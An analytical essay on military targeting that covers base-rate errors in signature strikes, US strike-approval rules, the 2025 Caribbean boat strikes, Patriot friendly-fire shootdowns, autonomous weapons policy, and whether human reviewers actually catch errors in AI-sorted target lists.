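Even a fairly accurate pattern can produce mostly wrong matches if few of the people under observation are fighters. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 people in a district are fighters. A pattern that flags 80 per cent of the fighters and 1 per cent of the other 99,000 people would produce 800 correct matches and 990 wrong ones. About 55 per cent of the people it flagged would not be fighters.

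Statisticians call the neglect of this effect the *base-rate fallacy*, the base rate here being the 1 per cent. Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter most:

| Assumption changed | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 990 | 45% |
| Fighters are 10% of the population | 8,000 | 900 | 90% |
| Fighters are 0.1% of the population | 80 | 999 | 7% |
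| Pattern wrongly flags 0.1% of others | 800 | 99 | 89% |
| Pattern catches every fighter | 1,000 | 990 | 50% |

The share of flagged people who are fighters depends mainly on how common fighters are among the people watched and how rarely the pattern flags anyone else. Catching more of the fighters barely raises it. This is also why Heller's signatures differ so much in practice. Hayden says the CIA observed a camp where men leapt off motorbikes and fired at targets. Nearly everyone at such a camp may be a fighter. "Military-age male" is at the other extreme. If a quarter of the district's people are men of fighting age, and all 1,000 fighters are among them, the signature flags 25,000 people, 4 per cent of whom are fighters.

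Nobody outside the government knows the real rates, and it is doubtful that anyone inside did, given the practice of counting dead men as combatants. A wrong-match rate of 1 per cent is not unreasonably high for software. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that most machine-learning tools for detecting computer intrusions still had false-alarm rates of around 1 per cent, with rare exceptions near 0.1 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because network traffic is very different from human behaviour.

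An analyst can specify which pattern of behaviour looks suspicious, or a program can learn a pattern that separates known examples from everybody else. *Would you mind being watched by machines?* (2025) warns that it is very hard to find out how relevant a learned pattern is. The US National Security Agency used learned patterns in SKYNET, a program that searched phone records for al-Qaeda couriers and treated habits such as swapping SIM cards as a sign of covert activity.

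A match needn't lead straight to a strike, and Hayden's "multiple threads" could make a large difference. Suppose analysts check all 1,790 matches against a separate source, and this second check passes 90 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the others. That leaves 720 fighters and 99 other people, so 88 per cent of the remaining matches are correct. But this result depends on the two sources making unrelated mistakes. A shopkeeper who sells to militants will be seen with them, will have their numbers in his phone and may appear in an informant's report as their associate. All three threads could come from his ordinary trade, so checking the second and third would do little to clear him.

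### Who could approve a strike

The White House tightened its control over strikes outside recognised war zones as the campaigns went on. Obama's counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, took charge of reviewing proposed targets in 2012, according to PBS's *White House Expands Role in Guiding Drone Targets* (2012). CBS News reports that in 2011 and 2012, commanders needed approval from seven decision makers, including the president, for strikes in Yemen and Somalia.

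Obama turned this practice into formal guidance in May 2013. Outside "areas of active hostilities", an attacker needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be hurt. Agencies reviewed proposed targets together, and the president decided when they disagreed. The administration never defined "areas of active hostilities". The ACLU's *Trump’s Secret Rules for Drone Strikes and Presidents’ Unchecked License to Kill* points out that the phrase has no basis in domestic or international law, so officials could change which rules applied to a place by describing it differently.

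Near certainty was a demanding standard, but it still depended on what the attackers believed they were seeing. In December 2013, American missiles hit a convoy near Radda in Yemen that was taking a bride to her new village, killing 12 men from the two families. The strike was apparently aimed at three people in one of the vehicles, who escaped, so it may not have been a signature strike. But it shows how little attackers can learn about men's purpose from seeing them travel in a convoy, in a country where most men carry guns.

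In his first term, President Donald Trump replaced the White House's case-by-case review of strikes with country plans within which commanders could act. President Joe Biden reversed this in October 2022. His rules required the president's permission for strikes on suspected militants everywhere except Iraq and Syria, along with near certainty that no civilians would be harmed (Kokotakis, 2023). The rules didn't cover strikes in defence of American forces, a sizeable gap described in Just Security's *Assessing Biden's New Policy Framework for Counterterrorism Direct Action*. A regional command could usually approve those strikes itself.

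Trump loosened the rules again in February 2025, giving commanders more freedom to decide whom to attack, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump eases requirements on military raids and airstrikes* (2025). It quotes a spokesman saying that "Biden-era bureaucracy" would no longer hold them back. Sebastian Gorka, Trump's counterterrorism director, derided the old system as an "8,000-mile UAV joystick". He told The Free Press that the president or national security adviser had previously signed off on every strike, and that people lower down now had this power.

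Gorka has a point about distance. A president reading a summary knows less about a man on a road in Somalia than the analysts who have watched him for a week, and the man may get away while they wait for an answer. But staff who must defend a case to seven people have a reason to drop a weak one. Neither arrangement corrects a bad signature, because a president and a colonel who both faithfully apply a pattern such as "military-age male" will kill the same people.

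### The boat strikes

Entous reported that officials late in the Bush administration discussed using armed drones to help Mexico fight drug traffickers, but the idea met opposition. On 2 September 2025, the US military destroyed a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people whom Trump called members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. By the end of that year, it had attacked more than 30 boats there and in the eastern Pacific and killed more than 100 people.

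In this campaign, the approved class is defined by affiliation with a group. In February 2025 the State Department designated Tren de Aragua and several drug cartels as terrorist organisations. That autumn the administration told Congress that the United States was in an armed conflict with cartels and that suspected smugglers were "unlawful combatants". An attacker must then decide whether a particular boat belongs to the class, using intelligence about its route, its cargo and the people behind the voyage.

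Sara Jacobs, a Democratic member of Congress, said after a classified briefing in October 2025 that officials didn't think they had to identify the individuals on board, only to show a connection to a designated organisation or an affiliate. The first strike may have met a higher standard. Admiral Frank Bradley, who commanded it, reportedly told lawmakers that all 11 people were on a list of approved targets. If so, that attack was closer to a personality strike, and Jacobs's account describes the campaign that followed.

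Trump authorised the campaign, and the White House says Hegseth authorised Bradley to carry out the September attack. Bradley then ordered a second strike, which killed two survivors of the first. Hegseth said he watched the first strike live but left before the second, and that he supported Bradley's decision. Membership of the targeted class alone couldn't justify the second strike, because the law protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting, whatever group they belong to.

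US officials say their intelligence reliably links the boats to drug trafficking and that sinking them saves American lives. A Justice Department opinion reportedly treats the drugs as a lawful target because selling them pays for the cartels' violence. Washington made a similar argument for bombing Islamic State's oil trucks, but few people doubted that there was a war in that case. In Heller's scheme, raising money for an armed group doesn't make a person targetable, and a crewman carrying cocaine is further from the fighting than a driver carrying rockets. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, rejected the premise that there was an armed conflict. He called for a halt to the attacks and said states should deal with trafficking through law enforcement, using lethal force only against an imminent threat to life.

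There is also some doubt about how reliably the military identifies boats carrying drugs. Citing Coast Guard figures, Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, has said that the service finds no drugs on roughly a quarter of the boats it boards on suspicion. The military may choose its targets more carefully than the Coast Guard chooses boats to search, since a mistaken search does much less harm. But the military's mistakes are harder to detect, because a missile usually destroys the evidence a boarding party would find. The United States sent the two survivors of an October 2025 attack home to Ecuador and Colombia, and Ecuador released its citizen for lack of evidence of a crime. Better intelligence about cargo would reduce such doubts but wouldn't answer Türk's objection, which applies equally to boats that are carrying drugs.

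## How do standing engagement rules for air defences and autonomous weapons work?

Analysts may watch a suspected fighter for days before a signature strike. An air-defence crew also attacks targets that fit a pattern, but radar and software do the matching, and the crew may have a minute or less to object. Commanders therefore make most of the decision beforehand by setting an engagement envelope.

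### The parts of an envelope

The *target profile* describes what the weapon may fire at, in terms its sensors can measure. Radar measures things like speed, height and heading, but not hostility, and a separate device records whether the object answers a coded radio query. A commander who wants to stop enemy missiles has to translate "enemy missile" into readings like these, and anything else that produces the same readings also fits the profile.

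The *area* may be a block of airspace or the ground that the weapon protects. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries did not fire at six Iraqi missiles because the missiles weren't falling on anything the batteries had to defend.

The *period* matters because surroundings change. A target profile that is safe to use over an empty sea at noon may be dangerous at three o'clock, when friendly aircraft are flying home. A cap on the *number of engagements* keeps the system from repeating a single error until it runs out of ammunition.

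*Stopping conditions* determine when the weapon must stop firing or get new instructions. The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to finish an engagement within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do this must end the engagement or get more input from an operator.

A tight limit on one part can make up for a loose limit on another. A target profile of "anything moving fast" is crude, but it may be adequate for ten minutes over a mile of empty water. Over a busy air corridor, the other limits would have to be much tighter.

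### Hold, tight and free

Commanders use a *weapons-control order* to widen or narrow when air-defence crews may fire. Western forces use three such orders. Under "weapons hold", crews fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. "Weapons tight" lets them fire at aircraft they have positively identified as hostile. "Weapons free" lets them fire at anything they haven't positively identified as friendly.

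The big difference between "tight" and "free" is whether air defences may fire on an aircraft that nobody can identify, which only "free" allows. When a commander switches from "tight" to "free", the radar and software stay the same, but a friendly pilot with a broken transponder is in much more danger.

All three orders allow self-defence. Even under "hold", a crew may fire at something it believes is attacking it, so how the crew forms that belief matters a great deal.

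### From detection to firing

Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, describes how the Patriot gets from a radar echo to a launch. John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory whose work on the system began in the late 1970s. The sequence runs roughly as follows:

1. The radar detects an object, and the computer classifies it as an aircraft or a type of missile.
2. The crew adds any outside information it has and applies the rules of engagement.
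3. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the launch or nothing happens. In automatic mode, the system launches unless an operator stops it.
4. The interceptor flies to the target. An operator can still abort it on the way.

If the operator is distracted, the system therefore won't launch in semi-automatic mode but can launch in automatic mode. Hawley's main complaint about automatic mode is that it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which a crew can influence the engagement.

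Once sailors set the US Navy's Phalanx gun to automatic, it searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target on its own. A missile flying just above the waves may come over the horizon less than two minutes before impact, and the gun can reach it only in the last few seconds.

The Patriot's automatic logic came from Safeguard, a short-lived 1970s system for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where very little else flies. The Patriot works lower down, among aircraft, and early studies that Hawley took part in found the automatic mode unsuitable against conventional air threats. The Army at first told crews not to use it, but came to rely on it after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War.

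### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry.

The Patriot crew saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent a coded *identification friend or foe* (IFF) query and got no reply. The track had met every criterion for an anti-radiation missile, so they fired in self-defence.

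The classification rule was too broad. Its programmers had based the criteria on the many different anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a descending Tornado met those criteria. The board thought they should have been "much tauter" and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The crew also had little other information. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and had no wider picture of the airspace. Coalition aircraft used two kinds of IFF code, but nobody had loaded the unencrypted codes into this battery's equipment. The encrypted channel was working on the ground, but the aircraft's IFF system had probably lost power, a fault that might not trigger a cockpit warning.

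A human approved this launch, but the approval didn't help because the crew largely repeated a test that the aircraft had already failed. The Patriot's computer counted a missing IFF reply as evidence of a hostile missile, and the crew's query went unanswered for the same reason.

Waiting might have saved the Tornado, because the British board concluded that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had put little effort into teaching them to recognise false alarms. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the engagement rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed those rules among the contributory factors.

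### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. By Hawley's account, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. The system could still select tracks to engage, but it couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready".

In early April, interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the director only meant to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, it switched on its seeker, which found no missile and locked on to a nearby US Navy F/A-18. The interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

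The only remaining check on the decision to fire was the switch that also fired the weapons. The tactical director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure.

The official inquiries put much of the blame on individuals. According to a Washington Post story reproduced by the AI Incident Database, a military investigation attributed the death to operators at two batteries. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, since the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. He has a good case, but he isn't a neutral witness, because he had been warning the Army about automatic mode since 1992.

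The Air Force then barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and no Patriot fired again in that campaign. The drawback of such a rule in the long term is that it leaves units little time to get permission. Slides from an MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) course give flight times of three to four minutes for one type of Iraqi missile and six to seven for another.

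### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi missiles threatening the areas they defended, with eight successes and one probable success.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to one for roughly every 20,000 flights. The error rate was very low per flight but much higher per engagement. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts only 11 engagements by American Patriot units in total, so 18 per cent of them hit friendly aircraft. The base-rate problem from signature strikes applies here too, because enemy missiles were rare compared with friendly flights. With half as many mistakes, one engagement in ten would still have hit a friendly aircraft.

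The rate per flight is only a rough measure, because some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft.

Operational tests had already shown the Army that the Patriot misclassified aircraft, but Hawley found that this knowledge hadn't reached operator training. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) cites an Army briefing that reported too few positive identifications of aircraft during exercises in the region and recommended manual operation.

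The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. Hawley made a similar recommendation after the war but later doubted that people could do the job, which an Army general had described to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". He concluded that it was, in many respects, unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated weapon reliably. In manual mode, an inattentive operator doesn't endanger friendly aircraft but can let a real missile through.

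Giving the decision to a senior officer doesn't solve the problem by itself. On 22 December 2024, the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook two American F/A-18s for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The captain decided to fire. The ship shot down one jet, whose two crew members ejected safely, and its second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system was faulty and that the sailors on watch didn't know. Navy investigators still held the captain responsible, because his decision was wrong given all the information available to him.

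Ceasing fire was also a problem. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), word of possible friendly fire spread over the next few minutes without anyone giving an order. Even an envelope with a good rule for ceasing fire can depend on somebody hearing the call and acting on it.

Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es during an Iranian attack in March 2026, and all six crew members survived, according to the Associated Press' *US Says Kuwait Mistakenly Shot Down 3 American Fighter Jets* (2026). Cumhuriyet's *Kuveyt’te üç F-15 savaş uçağı nasıl düşürüldü?* describes conflicting early accounts, some blaming a Kuwaiti fighter and others a Patriot. If a fighter shot them down, the incident has little to do with automatic fire.

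### Kill boxes and searching weapons

A *kill box* is a block of ground and the airspace above it in which pilots may attack targets without coordinating each strike with the commander who controls the area. Pilots must still identify their targets and follow the rules of engagement, so advance approval of the area does not permit them to attack everything inside it.

*Loitering munitions* circle over an area and dive on a target when they find one. With many models, an operator watches a video feed and chooses the target, but Israel's Harpy searches for radar signals and attacks the source without an operator choosing a particular radar. The limits on its attacks are mostly a type of signal, a search area and the time until its fuel runs out. Each Harpy can attack only once because it destroys itself in the attack.

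The better-documented autonomy in Ukraine is narrower, because a person still chooses the target. By 2025, both sides were using small drones with *terminal guidance*. A pilot picks out a vehicle on a screen, and software steers the drone through the last stretch even if jamming cuts the radio link. The software may still lose the vehicle or switch to another one.

The evidence is weaker for drones that search for their own targets. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said that a Russian drone called the V2U could find and select targets by itself. Investigators can learn from wreckage what software a drone could run, but rarely who or what chose the target on a particular flight. Manufacturers' videos have the same limitation, because a strike looks much the same whether a pilot or a program picked the target. Manufacturers also want to sell their drones. Their claims are reasonable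 evidence that the technology exists, but not of how often armies trust it to search alone.

### Who selected the target?

Under the US directive, these distinctions affect how much scrutiny a weapon gets. An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it, though the deputy defense secretary can waive this in cases of urgent military need. A purely semi-autonomous weapon doesn't need that review. As CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision, the policy doesn't require a "human in the loop", so the definitions matter a great deal.

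A drone with terminal guidance is semi-autonomous because an operator has selected the specific vehicle it will attack, whereas the Harpy is autonomous because its user has chosen only a class of target. Weapons sent against a group of targets are harder to classify, for example when a tank formation scatters before a drone swarm arrives.

Suppose the operator selected 10 tanks, and the drones search nearby villages and find 12 vehicles of the same shape. The operator never saw the extra two, whose crews surrendered that morning, and the drones' software now determines whether those two belong to the group. The paperwork could still describe all 12 as part of a target group that a human selected.

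Limits on flight time and search area matter even for weapons that the directive calls semi-autonomous, because these limits help restrict attacks to the selected group of targets rather than any target of the same class.

The directive counts certain homing missiles as semi-autonomous if the user's tactics "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in view when the seeker switches on. This leaves some chance that something else will be in view, and the F/A-18 shootdown shows what can happen then.

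The definition also lets software identify targets, rank them and bring them to the operator's attention, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select. The operator keeps formal authority, but the software can still end up making the choice without anyone noticing, because an operator who accepts the top item on every list counts as having "selected" each target.

In July 2026, after the White House had ordered a revision of the directive, Noah Tan argued in Just Security that the definitions needed an update, not an overhaul. The example of the scattered tanks supports the case for a limited change. The directive doesn't specify how long a group remains the same group after it disperses, or who must check. A rule on both points would be a fairly small edit, but it would do less about the operator who accepts the top item on the list, because that problem lies in how people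 use the system.

### Why missiles are the easier case

The argument for envelopes is strongest for incoming ballistic missiles. Even Hawley, one of the Patriot's sharper critics, considers such engagements too complex and too short for direct human participation. The War on the Rocks commentary treats automated air defences as the closest precedent for AI targeting, but stresses that they operate within narrow limits humans set in advance.

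Holding fire can also do more harm than firing by mistake. The MIT slides suggest that failing to launch could lead to thousands of deaths, whereas shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If the death tolls are 1,000 and ten, firing does less expected harm whenever the chance that the missile is real exceeds about 1 per cent, which would justify firing quickly.

But this reasoning doesn't apply to the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile threatens a radar and the soldiers near it, not a city. If a real missile would kill about as many people as a mistaken launch, the crew should fire only when the target is more likely than not to be a missile. The Patriot's designers and commanders had applied an approach built for catastrophic threats to a threat where the possible losses from holding fire and from firing by mistake were much closer to equal.

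The US directive exempts supervised autonomous weapons from senior review if they defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks and target equipment ("materiel") rather than people. Because the exemption depends on what the weapon is intended to hit, an air-defence system designed to shoot down missiles can qualify even though it may mistake a crewed aircraft for a missile.

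Much of this case does not apply when the target is a person or a building among civilians. A ballistic missile has a distinctive flight path and remains a weapon until it lands, whereas a person's movements are much weaker evidence that they are a legitimate target, and they may be wounded or trying to surrender by the time the weapon reaches them. A house is not an incoming threat, though attackers may still need to act quickly because a commander might leave it or because troops are under fire from it. But they can often wait for another source of information, and missing an opportunity to attack usually does less harm than letting a warhead land on a base.

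Mistakes are also easier to find in air defence. When the Patriot shot down the Tornado, both governments knew who had been killed, and investigators had the wreckage, a data recorder and statements from witnesses on both sides, so they could work out which criterion had failed. If a searching drone hits a tractor that resembles a military vehicle, the attacking force may have no one on the ground to examine the wreck.

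## When does sign-off on each strike add control?

Sign-off on each strike adds control if the approver stops wrong targets more often than right ones. The right to refuse isn't enough. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held its fire, but its main check repeated one the computer had already made. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 said people who approve AI targeting may likewise lack the information, time or ability to challenge the software's proposals.

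Turned around, that complaint gives most of a test. Case sign-off adds control if the reviewer has:

1. information independent of the sorting;
2. time to use it;
3. power to refuse; and
4. a record of refusals that track real errors.

Sources are independent only if their mistakes are unrelated. A second analyst who watches the same drone video can catch something the first carelessly misread, but can't see a family that went indoors before the recording began.

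An officer's power to refuse a strike depends on more than rank. An officer who must write a page to justify refusing a strike, but can approve it with one click, will probably refuse less often. A refusal also achieves little if the targeting staff can send the same nomination to the next officer on shift.

A reviewer with information, time and power can stop mistakes. Only the record shows whether the reviewer does so, and it is the hardest part of the test to get.

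### A queue of 1,000 candidates

Suppose software sorts 1,000 candidate targets into an approved class, and 100 of them don't belong there. These invented numbers illustrate what different kinds of review can achieve.

| Review | Wrong strikes stopped | Wrong strikes left | Valid targets refused | Time for the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | None |
| 20 seconds each, catches 10% of errors | 10 | 90 | 0 | 5.6 hours |
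| One hour each, with an independent source, catches 70% of errors | 70 | 30 | 45 | 1,000 hours |

The bottom row assumes that the independent check also refuses 5 per cent of the 900 valid targets. About 9 per cent of the strikes approved in the quick review are wrong, compared with 3.4 per cent after the slower one. The 20-second review time matches one reported from Gaza, though that report is disputed.

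The slower review prevents 60 more wrong strikes than the quick one, and takes about 17 hours of staff time for each additional strike prevented. The 45 refusals of valid targets are also a military disadvantage. Staff can resubmit a building with better evidence, but a mobile missile launcher may have gone by then.

At the pace Kurilla described, more than 1,000 targets a day, an hour of review per target would take at least 125 people working eight-hour shifts. That is a lot for a modern targeting staff. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American corps using the Maven system needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 support staff. But 125 reviewers is also a small fraction of the labour that the software saved, so on these rough figures, a shortage of reviewers is partly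 a choice about how to use that labour. The hour's delay is harder to solve, since extra staff don't help when the target is about to move.

Extra time helps only if the reviewer has independent information. Suppose 60 of the 100 errors come from an out-of-date database of buildings, and the reviewer consults the same database. The reviewer misses all 60 and catches 70 per cent of the other 40, or 28, so 72 wrong strikes remain after 1,000 hours of work.

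### Why a low refusal rate proves nothing by itself

A low refusal rate does not by itself show that a reviewer is rubber-stamping. In the example, the 20-second reviewer is rubber-stamping, and refuses 10 candidates out of 1,000, or 1 per cent. Now suppose that better software gets only 10 of the 1,000 wrong, and that a careful reviewer catches 70 per cent of those errors without refusing any valid targets. This reviewer refuses seven candidates, or 0.7 per cent, and leaves three wrong strikes instead of 90.

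A high refusal rate doesn't prove control either. The independent check in the table refuses 115 candidates, but someone who refused 115 at random would stop only 11 or 12 wrong strikes and reject more than 100 valid targets.

Refusals can also be rare because staff have learned not to nominate targets that would be refused. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, warn that anyone who counts how often a superior overrules a subordinate must correct for this self-censorship. A strict reviewer might therefore see few bad nominations and refuse hardly any, while having a large effect on what staff put forward.

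To judge a reviewer, an auditor needs to know what share of wrong candidates and what share of valid candidates the reviewer refuses. Somebody therefore has to find out which candidates were wrong, including those the reviewer approved. Investigations after strikes could supply some of this information, but armies often can't reach the site, and the investigations don't cover refused candidates because those aren't struck.

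A force could instead plant the errors itself. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes deliberately inserting mistakes into an AI system's output to see whether its users notice. In its hypothetical military scenario, command-and-control operators receive false threat analyses, some mildly wrong and some with potentially lethal consequences, and should find the mistakes by checking the analyses against other data.

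If reviewers caught 35 of 50 planted errors, the best estimate of their detection rate would be 70 per cent, with a margin of about 13 points either way. The drill would also need valid nominations, because a reviewer who refused everything would get a perfect score on the planted errors. Someone would also have to make sure no planted target reached a pilot. The main weakness is that a drill tests only the kinds of mistake its planners thought of, which might not include a school inside an old military compound.

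### Why a sensible superior may rubber-stamp

The distinction between formal and real authority also comes from Aghion and Tirole's paper. They were writing about companies, but their model explains how someone with every right to overrule a subordinate can end up never doing so.

A superior must choose among several projects that look alike at first. She learns how good they are with probability *E*, and her subordinate learns with probability *e*. Each can raise that probability by working harder. If she is informed, she picks the project she likes best, which is worth *B* to her. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his own favourite, which is worth *αB* to her on average. The number *α* lies between zero and one and measures how well his preferences match hers. Her expected payoff is:

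**E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B − the cost of her effort**

In the middle term, she has only formal authority. She could overrule him, but she approves because she knows too little to choose better, which leaves him with real authority.

She should keep investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals *(1 − αe)B*, the value of being informed minus what she would get by trusting her subordinate. Checking can gain her half of *B* if *αe* is 0.5, but only a twentieth if it is 0.95. A superior with a very good subordinate therefore has little reason to check his work, even though he still makes mistakes.

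People seem to behave this way with machines. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that found people made significantly more over-reliance errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Better sorting reduces errors but can also make the reviewer less likely to catch those that remain.

Aghion and Tirole find that overload has the same effect, because a superior with more subordinates gives less attention to each. They conclude that a company should accept some overload, since subordinates work harder when they expect less interference. This benefit mostly disappears when software does the sorting. A program runs the same way however often an officer overrules it, so a military that floods the officer with nominations gives up control without gaining initiative.

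Urgency makes matters worse. In another version of the model, the project earns money for as long as it runs, so every hour of checking costs something. Ignoring interest, the superior should approve at once if:

**α ÷ (1 − α) ≥ h × T**

Here *h* is the initial rate at which checking would settle the question, and *T* is the time before the opportunity expires. If *α* is 0.9 and checking settles one case an hour on average, she should approve, without checking, any opportunity that lasts less than nine hours.

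That conclusion doesn't carry over directly to a targeting officer, because a bad project in the model usually earns the superior little or nothing, while a wrong strike can kill a family. Suppose a candidate is 90 per cent likely to be valid, a valid strike has a value of *V*, and a wrong one does harm of *H*. An officer who can't check should approve only if 0.9 × *V* is greater than 0.1 × *H*, and so should refuse if the harm would be more than nine times the value. Legal duties apply in addition to this calculation. An officer who can't check will rubber-stamp only if they treat a mistake as minor, or if the organisation punishes delay more than error.

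Aghion and Tirole also consider a case in which one of the projects would harm the superior, so she can insist on evidence that rules it out before she approves anything. This works only with what they call *hard* information, which the other party can verify instantly and without effort. *Soft* information is only a suggestion. A recent, dated image of a building's entrance is fairly hard, whereas a score of 0.93 from a program is soft. An officer with two minutes might still keep some real authority by demanding hard evidence that rules out the worst possible mistake, such as striking a building with children inside.

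### The best limit on a subordinate's choices

A superior may have no chance to review individual decisions. The economist Bengt Holmström studied this problem in *On The Theory of Delegation*. His model is equivalent to approving a class of targets without sign-off on each strike. The superior, or principal, sets the permitted actions in advance. The subordinate, or agent, then learns the facts and chooses among those actions.

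In the standard version, a number *θ* represents the facts and is equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and one. The principal's ideal action is *θ* and the agent's is *θ + b*, where *b* is the agent's bias. Each loses the square of the distance between the action and their ideal. In targeting, the action might be the level of civilian risk to accept, and the agent might be a field commander who would always accept slightly more risk than the government, as principal, wants.

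Holmström showed that the principal does best in this case by allowing a continuous range of actions, which here means setting a cap, *c*. When the agent's ideal is below the cap, he takes it, and the principal loses *b²*. Otherwise he chooses the cap itself, and the principal loses *(c − θ)²*. Averaging over all values of *θ* gives:

**Average loss = b² × (c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³] ÷ 3**

The slope of this expression is *b² − (1 − c)²*, which is zero when *c = 1 − b*. That is the best cap. If the bias is 0.2, the cap is 0.8, and it reduces the principal's average loss from 0.040 to about 0.029. The formula holds for biases up to one half. At that point the agent chooses the cap whatever the facts, so his knowledge no longer affects the decision. (When the principal doesn't know the agent's bias, a single cap can still be best if she dislikes large errors strongly enough, according to *Optimal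 Delegation Under Unknown Bias*.)

The result supports advance limits. The principal does better by capping the agent's action than by giving the agent full discretion, even though she never sees *θ* or reviews a decision. But she can enforce the cap only because she can see the action. A casualty cutoff limits an estimate that staff write down before the attack, and the actual harm can exceed that estimate. If estimates come out at half the true expected harm, a cutoff of 10 lets a local commander approve strikes whose true expected harm is 20 people. The government could lower the cutoff to five, but only if someone had measured the error.

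Estimates that are right on average can still mislead. If 100 possible strikes should each be expected to harm 12 people, but random errors lead staff to estimate nine for half of them and 15 for the rest, the average estimate is exactly right. With a cutoff of ten, the local commander decides on the 50 strikes estimated at nine, and all 50 estimates are too low. A study that found the estimates accurate on average would miss this unless it looked separately at the strikes that fell just under the limit.

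### Do reviewers catch the software's mistakes?

Experiments on this question have had very different results, and much of the difference seems to depend on whether people can check the advice themselves.

In the most relevant recent test, in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues showed pictures of aircraft to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries, who had done the same exercise in 2022.

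For the main results, the researchers counted only the easier rounds, where people could confirm the right answer by eye. Using a statistical model, they estimated that when the AI advice was wrong, the chance of switching to it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. (The paper's raw figures, 3.9 and 9.0 per cent, are lower because they also count rounds when the advice was right.) Most people in both groups therefore kept an answer they could see was right when the AI disagreed.

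It is unclear why the cadets did better. The researchers suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain it, but knowledge of AI didn't predict resistance to bad advice in their analysis. Practice scores didn't predict it either, although the cadets had got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public, which is close to guessing. In any case, the cadets were students taking a survey for a little course credit, with no commander waiting for a decision.

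The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds. The measure counts any failure to switch to the correct answer, and roughly half the rounds had correct advice. The figure therefore appears to overstate distrust by including many cadets who were already right.

Cadets changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of cases) than when told that testing was still under way (4.6 per cent). This was sensible given what they knew, but the researchers had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so what the cadets were told about testing didn't indicate whether a particular answer was correct. An officer who approves a nomination because the software passed its tests is relying on the testers and hasn't checked the target.

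People do much worse when they can't look at the evidence again. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. They then saw one of the images without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, participants answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile.

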